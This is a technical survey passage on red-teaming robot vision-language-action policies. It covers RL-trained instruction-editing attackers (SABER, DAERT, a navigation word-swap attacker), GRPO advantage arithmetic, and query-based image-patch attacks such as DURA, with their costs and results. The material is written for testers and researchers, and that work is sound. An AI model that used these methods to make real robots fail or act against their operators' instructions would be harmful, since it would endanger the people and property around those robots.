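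Rollouts take up most of the time. Six iterations of ten instructions make 60 per task, or 600 for the ten Goal tasks. The scores in Srikanth and colleagues' example archive all correspond to success rates in whole tenths, which suggests ten rollouts per instruction, or about 6,000 for one run of the search. That is manageable in simulation, but on a real arm it would take 100 hours at one minute per attempt, including the reset. The redirection search can use 128 rollouts for a single scene and target before it shortens and verifies the sentence.

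Ten rollouts also give only a rough estimate of $p$. An instruction with a true success rate of 70% has about a 10% chance of succeeding in exactly five of ten rollouts, which would give it Q-DIG's highest possible score. Since the archive keeps the best of many such estimates, some of its entries will be there by luck. The remedy is to rerun the final instructions in scenes the search did not use. Watts and Cui did this when they searched for the phrasings that work best, which was the first step towards the rewriting rules they propose as a defence.

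Unnatural wording remains a problem even for Q-DIG. Srikanth and colleagues criticise ERT for sentences that no user would say, but their own opening example is the instruction to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". Such a failure is real in a security test, because a malicious user can type anything, but it provides little evidence about ordinary customers.

A change of meaning, which the validity rule is meant to exclude, is more serious. Q-DIG has no separate check for it. The picture in the prompt and the preference for instructions that sometimes work make it less likely but do not rule it out, and the 40 participants judged how human the sentences sounded, not their meaning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a language model much stricter rules for rewriting. The rewrite must keep every object, colour, material, spatial relation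 and goal, and add nothing, not even a speed or an order of steps. A vague phrase such as "the bowl" must stay equally vague. Several of Q-DIG's styles, including step-by-step instructions and added detail about the action, would break these rules. A tester who wants to claim that the robot fails when the same request is reworded should apply the strict rules, and describe looser rewordings as a test of what users might plausibly say.

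A rewrite that looks faithful can still be ambiguous in a particular scene, because a general word such as "bottle" may fit two objects on the table. Watts and Cui checked for this by hand and removed eight of the 23 sets of phrasings in which $\pi_{0.5}$ had shown a significant gap. Without that check, they could have blamed the policy in a third of these cases for failing on a request that a person might also have misunderstood.

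## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

A tester can run the rollouts once, to train a language model that edits instructions, and then use that model on new tasks and new robot policies instead of repeating a search for every new task.

Three features of the problem rule out simpler kinds of training. Edits are discrete, so one cannot change "bowl" slightly and measure the effect. The attacker has no gradients from the victim. The outcome is also delayed, since the attacker may make several edits and the robot then moves for a hundred steps or more before it is clear whether it will fail.

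Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and it needs only one number per finished attempt. The attacker is a network that assigns a probability to each possible series of edits $z$. The training program samples some edits, runs the robot with the edited instruction and computes a reward. It then moves the attacker's weights $\psi$ in the direction

$$A(z)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(z),$$

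where $\pi_\psi(z)$ is the probability the attacker gave to those edits. The advantage $A(z)$ is the amount by which the reward beat expectations. A positive advantage makes the same edits more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. The only gradient in the formula belongs to the attacker's own network, so the victim can stay a black box.

### Word swaps for navigation robots

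In *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made what they describe as the first attack on the instructions of navigation robots. They attacked a simulated robot that follows written directions through photographed houses. At every step, the attacker replaces one word for an object or place in the original directions with another such word from the same text, so "table" might become "stairs". It chooses the swap by multiplying two learned scores, one for how much the word matters in the current view and one for how much the replacement would disturb the robot.

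The attacker gains 3 points if the robot finally stops too far from its target and loses 3 if it stops close enough. Before that, the attacker loses a point for each step that brings the robot nearer and gains one for each step that doesn't. These step-by-step rewards make learning easier than a single reward at the end would. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward from the current situation, and the advantage is the actual total minus the prediction.

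Lin and colleagues trained the attacker and its victim in alternation. They first trained the robot alone, then the attacker against the frozen robot. Next they trained the robot on altered directions while the attacker stayed fixed, then the attacker against the improved robot, and so on. Each side's gain was the other's loss. Their main purpose was to produce hard training examples for the robot.

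The method was a weak attack. On R2R, a benchmark of written routes, the robot's success rate fell only from 58.7% to 57.3% in familiar houses and from 48.0% to 46.6% in new ones. The damage was greater on CVDN, where the directions come from a dialogue. In new houses, the robot's average progress towards its goal fell from 3.88 to 1.95 metres. But randomly chosen swaps reduced it to 2.15 metres, and swapping the word the robot attended to most reduced it to 1.89. Most of the harm therefore came from swapping important nouns, and training the attacker added little. Evaluations of other trained attackers need the same comparison with random edits.

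The attack was also not black-box, because the attacker's input included image features weighted by the robot's internal state. The word substitution also changed the instruction's meaning, since "stairs" does not mean "table". Lin and colleagues accept this change on the grounds that a person could spot the wrong word by looking around, which is a looser standard than requiring the instruction to describe the same task.

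### SABER's tools and reward

SABER, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, edits the instruction once, before the rollout, and never changes the victim. Its attacker is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with three billion parameters. The model works as a ReAct agent, which means that it alternates between reasoning in writing and calling tools. Each edit has two stages. A "find" tool lists the places where an edit is possible and prompts the model to choose one, and an "apply" tool then carries out the choice. The tools work at three levels:

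- Character tools insert, delete, replace or swap letters within a word, or change their case. They can imitate typing errors or misread print, as when "mug" becomes "rnug".
- Word tools replace, remove or add a word, or exchange one attribute for another.
- Clause tools insert a phrase or sentence, such as a request to verify something, a list of intermediate steps, an expression of uncertainty, an additional constraint or an additional objective.

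Within the limit of 200 changed characters, the attacker may call its tools at most four times. The program runs the robot once with the original instruction and stores the result. It then runs the robot with the edited instruction and compares the two rollouts. The reward is

$$R = R_O - \lambda P,$$

where $R_O$ measures how well the attack met its objective, $P$ is a penalty for visibility, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Both $R_O$ and $P$ lie between 0 and 1. The penalty grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters. Without it, the attacker would have no reason to use less than the full budget. An attacker that changes nothing receives a fixed negative reward, since doing nothing would otherwise be the safest way to avoid the penalty.

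Wu and colleagues trained three separate attackers. For the attacker that aims at task failure, $R_O$ is 1 if the robot succeeds with the original instruction and fails with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. For the other two, $R_O$ grows with the number of extra steps or extra constraint violations. The victim in training, $\pi_{0.5}$, failed 3.3% of the test rollouts without any attack, so unless the random seed is fixed, about 3% of harmless edits would earn the full task-failure reward by chance.

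### One step of GRPO

Lin and colleagues' critic had to learn what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used for SABER, does without a critic. The program lets the attacker try the same scenario several times and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula for the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$:

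$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the attacker edits one instruction in four ways. Two edits are small, with a weighted penalty $\lambda P$ of 0.1, and two are large, with a penalty of 0.4. One edit of each size makes the robot fail.

| Edit | Robot fails | $R_O$ | $\lambda P$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | yes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
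| Large | yes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Small | no | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.67 |
| Large | no | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.25 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so the first edit has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.25) / 0.52, or about 1.25. The update makes both damaging edits more likely, giving almost twice the weight to the small one. It makes both harmless edits less likely, especially the large one. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an edit, and usually penalises drift from the starting model. In SABER, the updates change only a small set of weights added to the language model (LoRA).

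Every tool call in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the first edit makes the robot fail and the second does nothing, the update reinforces both. The attacker learns to drop the useless edit only after other attempts in which the first edit works as well alone and incurs a smaller penalty.

If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the four rollouts. This is a serious problem at the start of training. If an untrained attacker makes the robot fail in 5% of attempts, 81% of groups of four will contain no failures. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) mentions one remedy from work on reasoning models, which is to discard groups with equal rewards and sample new ones.

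SABER's visibility penalty favors small edits even when no edit works. Suppose none of the four edits works and their penalties are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The rewards differ only slightly, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The smallest edit is reinforced more strongly than the best attack in the table, although it achieved nothing. The same thing happens whenever the robot fails with the original instruction, because $R_O$ is then 0 for every attempt. An attacker that rarely succeeds will mostly learn to make small edits. A tester who builds such a system could apply the penalty only to edits that cause a failure, so that groups without a failure don't affect what the attacker learns.

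Wu and colleagues solved this problem by adding supervised training before GRPO. They had GPT-5 mini, a larger commercial language model, carry out attacks with the same tools, then trained the three-billion-parameter model to imitate those attacks. When GRPO began, the attacker could already operate the tools and made the robot fail often enough for the rewards in a group to differ.

Training used the first seven tasks of each of the four LIBERO suites, with eight episodes per task. With groups of four, one pass over these 224 episodes would require 896 attacked rollouts and 224 unattacked ones. If each rollout took a minute, one pass would take about 19 hours on a real arm, and each of the three attackers has to be trained separately.

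### What SABER achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the attackers on the three remaining tasks in each suite, against $\pi_{0.5}$ and five policies not used in training. Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. Each objective has its own attacker, so the last two columns of this table describe different attacks from the first three.

| Suite | Success without attack | Success under attack | Points lost | Ratio of action length | Ratio of constraint violations |
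|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Goal | 100.0% | 51.1% | 48.9 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| All four | 93.9% | 73.3% | 20.6 | 1.55 | 1.33 |

The attack transferred well to other policies. Success fell by 16.7 points for $\pi_{0.5}$, the policy the attacker was trained against, and by an average of 21.3 points for the other five, so the edits evidently don't depend on a peculiarity of $\pi_{0.5}$. The transfer is less surprising given that all six policies do well on LIBERO, which repeats a small set of instructions. The test tasks were also only partly new, since tasks within a suite such as Goal or Spatial have much in common.

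Rollouts became 55% longer on average, but the increase was uneven. In Spatial, action length nearly quadrupled for one policy, GR00T N1.5, and rose about 1.6-fold on average for the other five. In Long, rollouts grew by only 15%, perhaps because they were already much longer and had less room before the time limit. The overall increase in constraint violations came almost entirely from Long and from Goal, where they rose 2.6-fold. The attacker trained to lengthen rollouts made Goal rollouts 2.6 times as long, so the extra violations there could occur just because the robot spends more time moving. Dividing violations by the number of steps in the same rollouts would test this explanation.

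The size of the edits also varied widely across the three objectives. The attacker trained to cause task failure changed 13 characters on average, the one trained to cause violations changed 64, and the one trained to slow execution changed 122, more than twice the length of a typical LIBERO instruction. An operator who reads the commands could easily notice an addition of that size.

Wu and colleagues compared SABER with GPT-5 mini, which used the same tools without reinforcement learning. SABER lowered success by 16.7 points and GPT-5 mini by 14.5. The two were also nearly level on action length (ratios of 1.38 and 1.37) and violations (1.27 and 1.25). SABER's figures here match those for $\pi_{0.5}$ elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison probably covers that policy alone, and the 2.2-point gap is about one of the 60 rollouts each policy received. The gain from training was mainly in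 concealment. SABER averaged 3.10 tool calls and 76 changed characters, compared with 3.93 and 169 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini had produced the examples for SABER's supervised start, so the small model matched its teacher with less than half the editing.

An ablation without the supervised start supports the account of GRPO's early difficulties. GRPO alone produced an attacker that lowered success by 8.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the full procedure. The paper's text puts the difference at 5.8 points, but its table implies 8.0. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attacker without a supervised start learned to make small edits that did little damage. The rewards would encourage this, but the evidence for it is doubtful. Their table lists 12 changed characters for GRPO alone and 76 for the full procedure, and the 76 appears to come from the comparison with GPT-5 mini, which covers all three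 objectives. The paper's own average for the task-failure attacker is 13 characters. If 13 is the right figure to compare, the two attackers made edits of about the same size, and those made without a supervised start were less effective.

Neither comparison isolates how much reinforcement learning contributed to the damage. That would require testing the attacker after its initial supervised training but before GRPO, and testing random edits with the same tools and budget. A similar test of random edits showed that Lin and colleagues' attacker had gained little from training.

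### Why Goal suffered most

Success fell by 48.9 points in Goal and 15.5 in Long. The drop in Goal was more than five times the drop in Spatial or Object. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to planning. They say Goal and Long demand more planning, while Spatial and Object depend more on perception. But if the difficulty of planning were the main reason, Long should have had the largest drop, because its tasks have several stages and take the most steps. Goal's tasks were the shortest, and the policies completed all of them when the instruction was intact.

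The rival explanation, that the scene reveals the task in every suite except Goal, fits this order better because it accounts for the big gap between Goal and the other three. It doesn't explain why Long lost more than Spatial and Object, but that difference is only about one rollout in 15 per policy, and a longer task gives a slight disturbance more chances to cause a failure.

SABER's edits don't have to preserve an instruction's meaning, and thirteen characters are enough to replace one object's name with another's. Some of the 48.9 points lost in Goal may therefore come from robots that correctly followed the altered instruction, and the rest from robots that were confused by it.

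A tester can easily separate these explanations by running every task with an empty instruction. If the robot still completes a task, it can infer that task from the scene. If the scene explains the pattern, SABER's edits should do little harm in those tasks, regardless of their suite or number of stages.

### Mode collapse

An attacker that learns only from its success rate tends to repeat the same attacks, a problem known as mode collapse. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes it in attackers trained against chat assistants.

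GRPO encourages the attacker to settle on a single edit. Suppose replacing one particular noun usually makes the robot fail. Whenever that edit appears in a group with weaker ones, its advantage is positive and its probability rises. The attacker then samples other edits less often, including some that would have worked equally well. Eventually, all attempts in a group are nearly the same edit with nearly the same reward, so the advantages shrink towards zero and provide little training signal for trying other edits.

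Relying on one edit hardly matters to someone who wants to break one robot, but it matters a lot to a tester, because a thousand failures caused by the same edit reveal only one weakness. SABER's attacker shows some signs of narrowing. Early in training, it used a wide range of tools and often inserted whole clauses. By the end, word-level edits dominated and character edits contributed little. Wu and colleagues interpret this as growing efficiency. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker had stopped exploring, and they don't report how varied the final instructions were. The search for misspellings that redirect the robot found very effective changes of three or four letters, but it could read the predicted actions. SABER's attacker had only the rollout's result, and may have abandoned character edits because random ones too seldom earned a reward.

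Srikanth and colleagues avoid the problem in Q-DIG by keeping a separate place in the archive for each style of wording. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* lists other remedies from work on language models, such as rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones.

### DAERT

Tong, He and colleagues (2026) changed the learning method in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*. Their system, DAERT, scores each choice of word by how often random continuations of the sentence would succeed. They call this evaluating a uniform policy, one that picks every possible next word with equal probability.

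The idea comes from ROVER, a method that He and colleagues developed to train language models on mathematics. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text after adding it, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible tokens. The value of choosing $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Standard Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, uses the highest value among the next tokens, so it measures how good the best continuation is. ROVER uses the average instead, which measures the share of all continuations that succeed.

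He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small puzzle. A program writes three letters, each chosen from A, B, C and D, and receives a reward of 1 for ACD, BDC, CAB or DBA. If the letters are chosen uniformly at random, each first letter has a value of 1/16, because only one of its 16 possible endings earns the reward. After A, the letter C has a value of 1/4 and the others have a value of 0. Q-learning settled on ACD and never produced the other three solutions. A program that always picked the letter with the highest uniform-policy value had to break the tie between first letters, and it settled on BDC.

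ROVER instead samples each token with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\rho)$, where the temperature $\rho$ controls how strongly it favours high values. With $\rho = 0.05$, for example, all four first letters are equally likely, but after A the program chooses C 98% of the time. It produces all four solutions and seldom makes a mistake.

No program could compute these averages over every sentence a language model might write, so ROVER represents the values through the model's own weights, relative to its starting weights. Like GRPO, it subtracts the group's average reward. On competition mathematics problems, ROVER raised the share solved at the first attempt by 8.2 points over existing methods, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts by 16.8 points. The larger gain over many attempts would be expected if the model had kept more of its different approaches.

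When applied to robot instructions, the method favours openings that can be completed in many damaging ways, and gives a low value to an opening that works only with one exact ending. He et al. proved that choosing the highest value leads to a correct answer, but the proof requires that each finished text always earns the same reward, either full or zero. Robots may not meet this condition, because a robot may fail only half the time under the same instruction. Suppose one opening has ten possible endings that each cause failure in half of rollouts, and another has ten endings of which one always causes failure and nine never do. Their values are 0.5 and 0.1, so the method favours the first opening and may miss the most damaging sentence. This is often acceptable for a tester who wants a broad collection of weaknesses.

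Tong and colleagues report that DAERT found more varied and more effective instructions than standard reinforcement learning did. Its instructions lowered average task success from 93.33% to 5.85%. Different sentences can still rely on the same trick. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains attackers to plant instructions that mislead language-model agents, shows that rewarding varied wording does not stop an attacker from settling on a few strategies. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, a catalogue entry on DAERT, lists synonyms, restructured sentences and added constraints among the rewrites, but all three of its examples are longer, more formal versions of a short command with added demands for precision. Three examples may not be representative, but a tester should count strategies as well as sentences before concluding that an attacker has explored widely.

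### Comparing SABER with DAERT

Success under DAERT was 5.85%, compared with 73.3% under SABER, but the two attackers worked under very different rules. SABER edits the user's sentence and pays for every visible change. DAERT writes a new sentence and can replace every word at no cost, provided that the result passes a series of checks. Failure First's *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, a summary that shares the paper's title, describes three of them:

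1. The sentence must be clean English text, without stray symbols or labels such as "Rewrite:". Otherwise the attacker receives a fixed reward of −0.2.
2. A separate language model must rate its similarity in meaning to the original at 0.6 or higher.
3. It must have no more than 50 words.

The original commands are often about ten words long, so the length limit leaves room for a lot of new text. In one of Promptfoo's examples, a command to put milk in a basket also includes instructions to turn the carton the right way and leave everything else undisturbed. A person would still know what to do, so this is a fairer test than naming a different object.

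The similarity check is stricter than anything in SABER, but it doesn't ensure that the task is unchanged. Its model was trained on sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 3, the rating for sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. In Spatial, a rewrite could send the robot to the wrong bowl and still score highly, because nearly all of the sentence would be unchanged. DAERT's results therefore need the same check by human readers as SABER's.

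Both groups tested $\pi_0$ on LIBERO, which allows a closer comparison than the overall averages do.

| | SABER (Wu and colleagues) | DAERT (Tong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to rewrite | edits to the original, up to 200 characters | a new sentence of up to 50 words |
| Check on meaning | none | similarity score of at least 0.6 |
| Cost of visible changes | yes | no |
| Policy attacked in training | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ |
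| $\pi_0$ success without attack, all suites | 91.7% | 93.33% |
| $\pi_0$ success under attack, all suites | 65.0% | 5.85% |
| Spatial | 86.7% | 7.4% |
| Object | 80.0% | 8.8% |
| Goal | 53.3% | 3.0% |

SABER had never attacked $\pi_0$ before the test, whereas DAERT trained on it. But direct training can't explain the whole gap, because DAERT's instructions also lowered OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 6.25% without further training, according to Failure First. DAERT's freedom to write a long new sentence probably matters more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ROVER is a better learning method than GRPO. Showing that would require using both methods to train the same attacker under the same limits and checks.

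DAERT's results on Spatial and Object also suggest that the scene doesn't always protect a robot from bad instructions. Even when a policy can infer the task from the camera image, it still processes the text, and a long, unfamiliar sentence can apparently disturb its movements. SABER's edits leave most of the familiar wording in place. The scene may well compensate for a missing or misleading word but not for a wholly unfamiliar sentence.

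Tong and colleagues also excluded $\pi_{0.5}$, which Failure First reports was "vision-dominant" and completed tasks even when told to take no action. The fall to 5.85% was therefore measured on a policy chosen partly because it responds to language. Yet SABER lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s score in Goal by 46.7 points, and changing one noun made it fail 49 of 50 rollouts at the stove. Its dependence on language varies too much between tasks to call the whole policy vision-dominant.

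Anyone who repeats the DAERT attack should add a control for instruction length. For each damaging instruction, the tester can write a plain one with the same task and number of words, and run it in the same scenes. If the robot fails with both, the attack has shown that the policy cannot handle long commands, which a tester could have learned without training an attacker.

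## Building an image patch from the robot's action outputs

A patch is harder to search for than an instruction because it has thousands of colour values (about 7,500 if it covers 5% of the camera image), and no language model can suggest good ones. An attacker who can only query the policy for actions can still estimate the gradient by changing the patch at random and comparing the resulting actions.

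### Gradient estimates for image classifiers

Researchers first developed such estimates to attack image classifiers, networks that label photographs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, moved one colour value of a photograph slightly up and then slightly down, and measured the loss $L$ each time:

$$\text{slope}_i \approx \frac{L(x_i + h) - L(x_i - h)}{2h}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the colour value being tested and $h$ is the size of the change, while all other values stay fixed. Methods like this are called zeroth-order because they use the value of the loss but not its derivatives.

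Suppose the loss is $z^2$ and the attacker is at $z = 1$. Probes at 1.1 and 0.9 give losses of 1.21 and 0.81, so the estimated slope is $(1.21 - 0.81)/0.2 = 2$, which is the true slope. Using only the starting point and the probe at 1.1 would give 2.1, because the curve bends upwards. With a probe on each side, the errors from the bend cancel.

Estimating the gradient this way takes many probes. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so at two evaluations per value, one full gradient takes 536,406 evaluations. At 20 milliseconds each, a single step takes about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore updated 128 values at a time. They also searched for changes on a coarse 32 by 32 grid, which has far fewer values, and enlarged the result to fit the photograph.

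In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed every colour value at once. Their evolution strategy measures the loss with random noise added to the whole image, then with the same noise subtracted, and averages over many noise samples to get a rough gradient. To make a classifier choose a particular wrong label, they needed a median of 11,550 queries when it returned the probability of every label, 49,624 when it returned only the top label with its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned the label alone.

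### The score-function estimator

The method of Ilyas and colleagues uses the score-function estimator, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives in general form. Let $u$ be the list of numbers that describes the patch. The attacker tries noisy versions $z = u + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The goal is to lower their average loss $J(u)$. The derivation has four steps.

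1. Write the average as an integral over all possible versions, each weighted by its probability density $q(z \mid u)$:
$$J(u) = \int L(z)\, q(z \mid u)\, dz.$$
2. Differentiate with respect to $u$. Only $q$ depends on $u$, so the loss stays as it is:
$$\nabla_u J(u) = \int L(z)\, \nabla_u q(z \mid u)\, dz.$$
3. Replace $\nabla_u q$ with $q\,\nabla_u \log q$, which is equal to it by the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The integral is now an average again, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling.
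4. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_u \log q = (z - u)/\sigma^2 = \epsilon/\sigma$.

With $K$ samples, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(L_k - b\right)\frac{\epsilon_k}{\sigma}.$$

The attacker multiplies each random change to the patch by the loss $L_k$ it produced, averages the results, and moves the patch in the opposite direction. The attacker needs only the policy's actions from the policy to compute $L_k$. The attackers in the previous section learned from the same identity, but they edited a sentence instead of adding noise.

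The constant $b$ is a baseline and matters a great deal in practice. In the one-dimensional example, let $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon$ be 1 or −1. Without a baseline, the two probes contribute $1.21/0.1 = 12.1$ and $-0.81/0.1 = -8.1$. Their average is 2, but either one alone is badly wrong. With $b = 1$, they contribute 2.1 and 1.9. Subtracting a constant does not bias the estimate, because the noise averages to zero.

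The estimate describes the smoothed loss $J$, not the loss at $u$ itself. This helps with OpenVLA, whose decoded actions change in steps of about 0.007. A tiny change to the patch may leave every action unchanged, so the estimated slope would be zero. Wider noise pushes some predictions into the next bin, which gives the average loss a usable slope.

The gradient estimate is less accurate when the search covers more values. If the loss is roughly linear across the probes and the baseline is good, the squared error of the estimate is about $(D+1)/K$ times the squared length of the true gradient, where $D$ is the number of values and $K$ is the number of samples. With 2,048 samples, the typical error is 1.9 times the length of the gradient for 7,500 colour values and a quarter of its length for 128 values.

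### How DURA builds a patch

Han and colleagues published DURA, short for diffusion-based unrestricted robotic attack, in August 2026. "Unrestricted" means the attack may repaint the patch completely instead of adding faint noise to a picture. The attacker sends recorded camera frames with a patch pasted in, receives the predicted actions as continuous numbers, and repeats this action query hundreds of thousands of times. The attacker also needs frames from several rollouts and a copy of an image generator, but doesn't need to know the correct action for any frame.

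The generator is a latent diffusion model. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. A third network, the denoiser, turns a noisy latent into a clean one over many small steps. DURA leaves all three networks unchanged and interferes with the latent between the steps:

1. **Start from an ordinary picture.** The program encodes the picture and adds noise, to about the halfway point of the generator's noise schedule.
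2. **Record an anchor.** It denoises the same picture without interference and stores the latent at every step.
3. **Blend.** At each step of the attack, it mixes 80% of the current attack latent with 20% of the anchor latent for that step.
4. **Denoise.** The generator carries out one step, which gives a latent $u$.
5. **Probe.** The program makes 2,048 noisy versions of $u$, decodes each into a patch, pastes the patch into the recorded frames and queries the policy.
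6. **Update.** It estimates the gradient from the losses, moves the latent against it and returns to step 3.

Han and colleagues list 200 denoising steps and 100 updates, which is consistent with a search that begins halfway through the schedule. The decoder then turns the final latent into the patch.

The loss is again the squared distance between the predicted actions and the attacker's target action, averaged over a batch of $B$ frames. DURA weights position errors by 1.0, rotation errors by 0.5 and gripper errors by 0.2. The same patch has to work in all the frames, which differ in scene, moment and instruction.

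The probes follow the generator's own rule for adding noise, $z_k = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,u + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_k$, where $\alpha_t$ comes from its noise schedule. The estimate is therefore

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(L_k - b\right)\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_k.$$

This is the estimator above with $\sigma = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The extra factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ appears because the rule shrinks $u$ before adding noise.

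The anchor keeps the patch close to a picture that the generator would have produced anyway. Each blend removes a fifth of the difference between the attack latent and the anchor. If the denoiser passed the rest on unchanged, only about 11% of an update would remain after ten more steps, and 100 equal updates in the same direction would move the latent at most five times the size of one update. The last few updates probably shape the patch much more than the early ones. A weaker anchor would let the attack move the latent further, but the picture would look stranger.

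### Why search latents instead of pixels

In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) had already used an image generator to design patches that hide people from object detectors. Their generator turns 128 numbers into a picture with 196,608 colour values. They ran an evolution strategy on those 128 numbers and limited their magnitude to keep the pictures looking natural.

The reduction is smaller for diffusion models. *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one whose latent has 16,384 numbers for a 512 by 512 pixel picture. That is about a fiftieth of the picture's colour values, but more than the 7,500 values a patch might have in a small camera image. Whether searching the latent means choosing fewer numbers therefore depends on the size at which the generator draws the patch.

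A second, possibly more important advantage is that random changes to a latent are more likely to change the predicted action enough to measure, because they alter whole shapes, colours and textures. Random changes to separate pixels add noise, and their effects on the robot's action may largely cancel out. The third advantage is appearance. On six automatic measures of image quality, DURA's patches were closer to the unaltered scene than patches from three pixel-based attacks, though these measures don't establish that a person would overlook an unexplained picture on the worktable.

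### DURA's results

As a baseline, Han and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' targeted patch attack, replacing its gradients with estimates from queries. The adapted attack searches pixels directly, with the same number of updates and queries as DURA. The table gives failure rates on LIBERO.

| Policy and suite | No patch | Pixel search | DURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 15.3% | 43.0% | 100.0% |
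| OpenVLA, Object | 11.6% | 36.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 20.8% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 46.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| OpenVLA, average | 23.5% | 42.3% | 86.0% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, average | 14.5% | 31.3% | 100.0% |

The pixel search achieved very little on OpenVLA, since an ordinary picture in the same place already made 39.5% of rollouts fail. Besides disrupting the task, DURA's patches moved OpenVLA's actions toward the target, which they matched on 67.3% of steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch. A printed patch also stalled a real Franka arm.

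Searching latents seems to have mattered more than having gradients, at least on $\pi_0$-FAST. DURA made every rollout fail there without gradients, while the pixel attack made 58.0% fail with them. On OpenVLA, DURA's failure rate fell from 100% with true gradients to 86.0% with estimated ones.

The comparison doesn't show which advantage of the latent space explains the result. A baseline that searched a coarse grid of colours and enlarged it, as Chen and colleagues did in 2017, would test this better. It would have few values to choose and would produce smooth changes, but it wouldn't use a model of natural images. If it performed nearly as well as DURA, the generator would mainly be improving the patch's appearance.

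Xia and colleagues provide some independent support for searching a generator's latents. They designed textures for everyday objects such as tablecloths and evaluated them in full rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT. They trained a small network to propose latents, rewarding those that disturbed the robot, instead of estimating a gradient. Among rollouts that succeeded with a plain coloured area, 57.9% failed with the chosen texture, compared with 44.7% for the best of three earlier patch attacks and 19.7% for random natural textures. They call the attack gray-box because the search also used maps of the policy's attention, which an outsider would not have.

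Against OpenVLA, DURA's black-box patches worked least well on the Goal suite, where edited instructions did the most damage. The textures of Xia and colleagues also had their weakest result there, at 20.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$. A policy may rely less on the image when it relies more on the instruction. But against OpenVLA-OFT, the textures worked slightly better on Goal than on Spatial or Long, so this pattern doesn't always hold.

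### What one patch costs

More queries per update gave DURA a more accurate gradient and a more damaging patch. The robot's failure rate under DURA rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048. Under the pixel search, it stayed between about 40% and 48% throughout. The 100% matches DURA's result on Spatial in the table, not its 86.0% average, so these figures probably describe Spatial alone.

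Han and colleagues give a default budget of 100 updates of 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries per patch. At ten queries a second, that would take about 5.7 hours. However, this budget counts one query per candidate patch, while their method pastes each candidate into a batch of frames and averages the loss over the batch. If a batch has 16 frames, a patch needs about 3.3 million predictions, which would take 91 hours at the same rate.

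The equations support the higher figure. They define the policy's output separately for each frame and compute each candidate's loss from all $B$ frames, so 204,800 must be the number of candidates scored, not the number of images sent. The batch size of 16 is less certain, because the paper gives it only where it describes the timing tests. A tester should budget for 204,800 times the number of frames in images, and report both numbers. Processing many images in parallel would save time but would not reduce the number of images the policy's operator could see arriving.

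An attacker can also estimate a gradient from full rollouts instead of single predictions. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) does this to design the surface texture of a 3 cm-radius sphere in the robot's workspace. To estimate the gradient, its method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), randomly moves each of the texture's 49,152 colour values up or down by the same small amount. It runs the task with that texture, then again with every change reversed. The loss combines failure at the task, deviation from the normal path and jerky changes of direction.

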